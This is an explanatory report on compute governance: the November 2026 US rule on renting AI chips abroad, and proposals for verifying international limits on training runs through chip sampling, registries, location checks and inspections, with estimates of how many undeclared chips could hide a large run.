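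Hardware rules apply before a training run starts, and customs officers can enforce some of them at the border. But these rules also burden many companies that will never train a large model, such as cloud companies that need the same chips only to answer users' questions. A threshold on the size of training runs does not burden those companies.

### US export rules at the end of 2026

US chip rules now depend partly on who uses a chip. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Renting chips in a third country avoided both requirements. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had also relaxed the policy on direct sales, replacing a presumption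 that licences for certain chips to China and Macau would be refused with a case-by-case review.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires chip exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre outside the US will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

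Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's limit applies to each data centre or group of "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a unified whole. This definition fits current training methods better than the 2023 order, which covered only single sites. Because the limit applies separately to each site or linked group, it doesn't cap the total that one Chinese company can rent.

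The rule also covers some chips that are already abroad. A data centre that later starts to use its chips for restricted customers needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The department will review applications case by case, so it may still license large rentals. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

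| Hardware rule | What the limit applies to | H100e | FLOP in 100 days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | One cluster in one data centre | 50,500 | 2.6e26 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Imports of most countries, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 2.6e26 |
| November 2026 rule | Computing that one data centre or linked group provides to restricted companies | 750 | 3.8e24 |

A run of 3.8e24 FLOP is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3's. The first line of the table takes the 8-bit reading of the order.

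Chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Exempt shipments require monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

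Exporters must now find out who a data centre's customers are. If the operator won't disclose them, the government presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The government could use these records and the monthly reports to build a partial inventory of chips in the countries where outsiders find it hardest to count the ones Chinese companies rent. But outsiders may never see the records, which cover only chips whose sellers follow the rule.

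### Inspecting a sample of chips

An agreement between rival states needs a more complete inventory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could check a country's training runs by looking at a random sample of its chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind published in 2022.) The plan has four steps:

1. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, copies part of the model from the chip's memory at random times, on average once every ten days, and stores a short digital fingerprint of the copy.
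2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. They then ask the developer which training run each fingerprint came from.
4. To test whether the developer's answer is true, inspectors repeat parts of the run on a small cluster that both sides trust.

The last step is an open research problem because nobody has a proven way to tell a real training record from a forged one.

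The number of chips to inspect depends on the share q of all chips that took part in the forbidden run. In a 30-day period, about 95% of the chips in the run would have stored at least one fingerprint. For a run spread over a year, inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one of those chips must check about

2.3 ÷ (0.95 × q)

chips a year, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.

If the world has 20 million H100s, roughly the stock at the end of 2025, a run of 1e27 FLOP over a year needs at least 32,000 of them at full 16-bit speed, or 0.16% of the total. Inspectors would then have to check about 1,500 chips, compared with 150,000 for a run of 1e25 FLOP. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so 150 inspectors could do the checks for the smaller run. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

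Real runs don't reach full speed, so they use more chips and are easier to catch. But the odds apply only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

These odds also assume that the sample is drawn from all the chips. Shavit therefore proposes a directory of chip owners that starts at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Each company that handled a chip before the final owner would be responsible if the chip disappeared. The final owner would report every resale or loss, and inspectors would check serial numbers to confirm that the owner still had the chips it listed.

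The directory's weak point is the chips sold before it existed. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of these in 2023, many without the necessary security features and some that governments might never find. Inspectors can detect only runs too large to take place entirely on these chips combined.

### Registries and location checks

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech way for two governments that distrust each other to know where each other's chips are. Countries would register their data centres and the chips inside, and foreign inspectors would check that a random sample was there. If chips might move between visits, cameras could watch them continuously. Registering chips and their owners could start within a year, but it would require political will, since millions of chips already exist and nobody tracks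 them centrally.

A high-tech way to locate chips is to have each one prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km away. With several servers, inspectors can narrow the chip's location to a region.

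This works only if nobody can get the secret key out of the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could keep the key from the most capable states, and expect secure new ones to take at least two years. A separate device attached to existing chips might be ready sooner, but someone would first have to find those chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that owners declare large clusters, meaning thousands of chips under one owner's control, even when they are spread over many places. They consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. At 30% utilisation, 5,000 H100e could do 2.6e26 ÷ 10 = 2.6e25 FLOP in 100 days, so their definition covers clusters well below the threshold in the 2023 order.

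Inspectors then have to establish four things: that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large jobs, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A violator needs to evade only one of these checks, so the scheme is about as reliable as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation on declared chips but only a 40% chance on undeclared ones, a careful violator would use undeclared chips and have a 40% chance of being caught.

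To check a declared cluster for other large jobs, inspectors need to bound how much computation it could have done in its unaccounted chip time. A site with 100,000 H100e can do 1.0e27 FLOP in 100 days at 60% utilisation. If inspectors have verified the jobs for 90% of its chip time, the remaining 10% allows a run of about 1.0e26 FLOP. To rule out a run of that size, they would have to account for slightly more than 90%, and for a larger share if several sites could pool their spare time.

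### How far undeclared chips loosen the bound

Undeclared chips add directly to this leftover capacity:

largest hidden run = (unaccounted share × declared chips + undeclared chips) × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Suppose that a country declares 2 million H100e, inspectors account for 98% of the chips' time, and the country has another 50,000 H100e that nobody knows about. The unaccounted time is equivalent to 40,000 H100e, so the total unmonitored capacity is 90,000 H100e. That allows a run of 4.6e26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The strict bound for a year at 60% utilisation is 3.4e27 FLOP.

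An inventory can therefore be almost complete and still miss enough chips for a very large run. The next table shows how many chips a run needs if all of them are undeclared.

| Size of run, FLOP | H100e, 100 days at 30% | Share of 20 million | H100e, one year at 60% | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 1,950 | 0.01% | 270 | 0.001% |
| 1e26 | 19,500 | 0.1% | 2,700 | 0.01% |
| 1e27 | 195,000 | 1% | 26,700 | 0.1% |
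| 1e28 | 1.95 million | 10% | 267,000 | 1.3% |

A training run of 1e27 FLOP needs about 195,000 H100e, or 1% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. No outside count is accurate enough to detect that many missing chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than three times as large. To rule out a secret run of this size, inspectors would need something like Shavit's directory, covering more than 99% of the world's chips.

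Making 1,500 random inspections a year would probably catch a 1e27 run on chips listed in the directory, but it would not catch the same run on unlisted chips unless inspectors happened to come across the building.

### How likely inspectors are to find a hidden site

Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centres may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, about the size of the clusters in the 2023 order, but that smaller sites will probably be too easy for a state to hide. They would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips and use site searches as a supplement. AI chips are also a narrower target, because more than 80% of data centre electricity went to other kinds of computing when they wrote.

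The closest thing to a numerical estimate is Epoch AI's guess that investigators have found about a quarter of chip smuggling, but we can't apply this to hidden sites. A data centre stays in one place and needs staff for months, which should make it easier to find than a shipment, but a government can do more to hide its own project than a smuggler can.

People may be the best source of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. It proposes interviews, mainly as spot checks, and intelligence work that includes dedicated tracking of the black market in chips. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which is meant to cover all four checks on its own. Three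 of these are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

Several layers should raise the odds of exposing a hidden cluster if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing it, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. But three of the layers rely on people, and a small, loyal staff makes whistleblowers rarer, interviews less revealing and spies harder to recruit, so their combined chance could be much closer to 50% than to 88%. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear. Sensors and taps on known chips could reveal little about an undiscovered cluster.

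### Objections to strict verification

The most practical objection is that the tools aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they review need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is much more progress. Inspections could start sooner, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

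A list of clusters could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. They are more concerned that verification could concentrate information and power in whoever runs it, so they would limit verification to large clusters. Citing the history of arms control, Shavit warns that very strict checks may put countries off complying at all. A looser scheme might therefore reveal more than a strict one if both sides would sign only the looser one.

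Even if a verification scheme works, training methods keep improving, so any chips outside the inventory can train a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't delay a given AI capability indefinitely. It could still cover the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences. If governments needed longer, they could limit the manufacture of AI chips, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.
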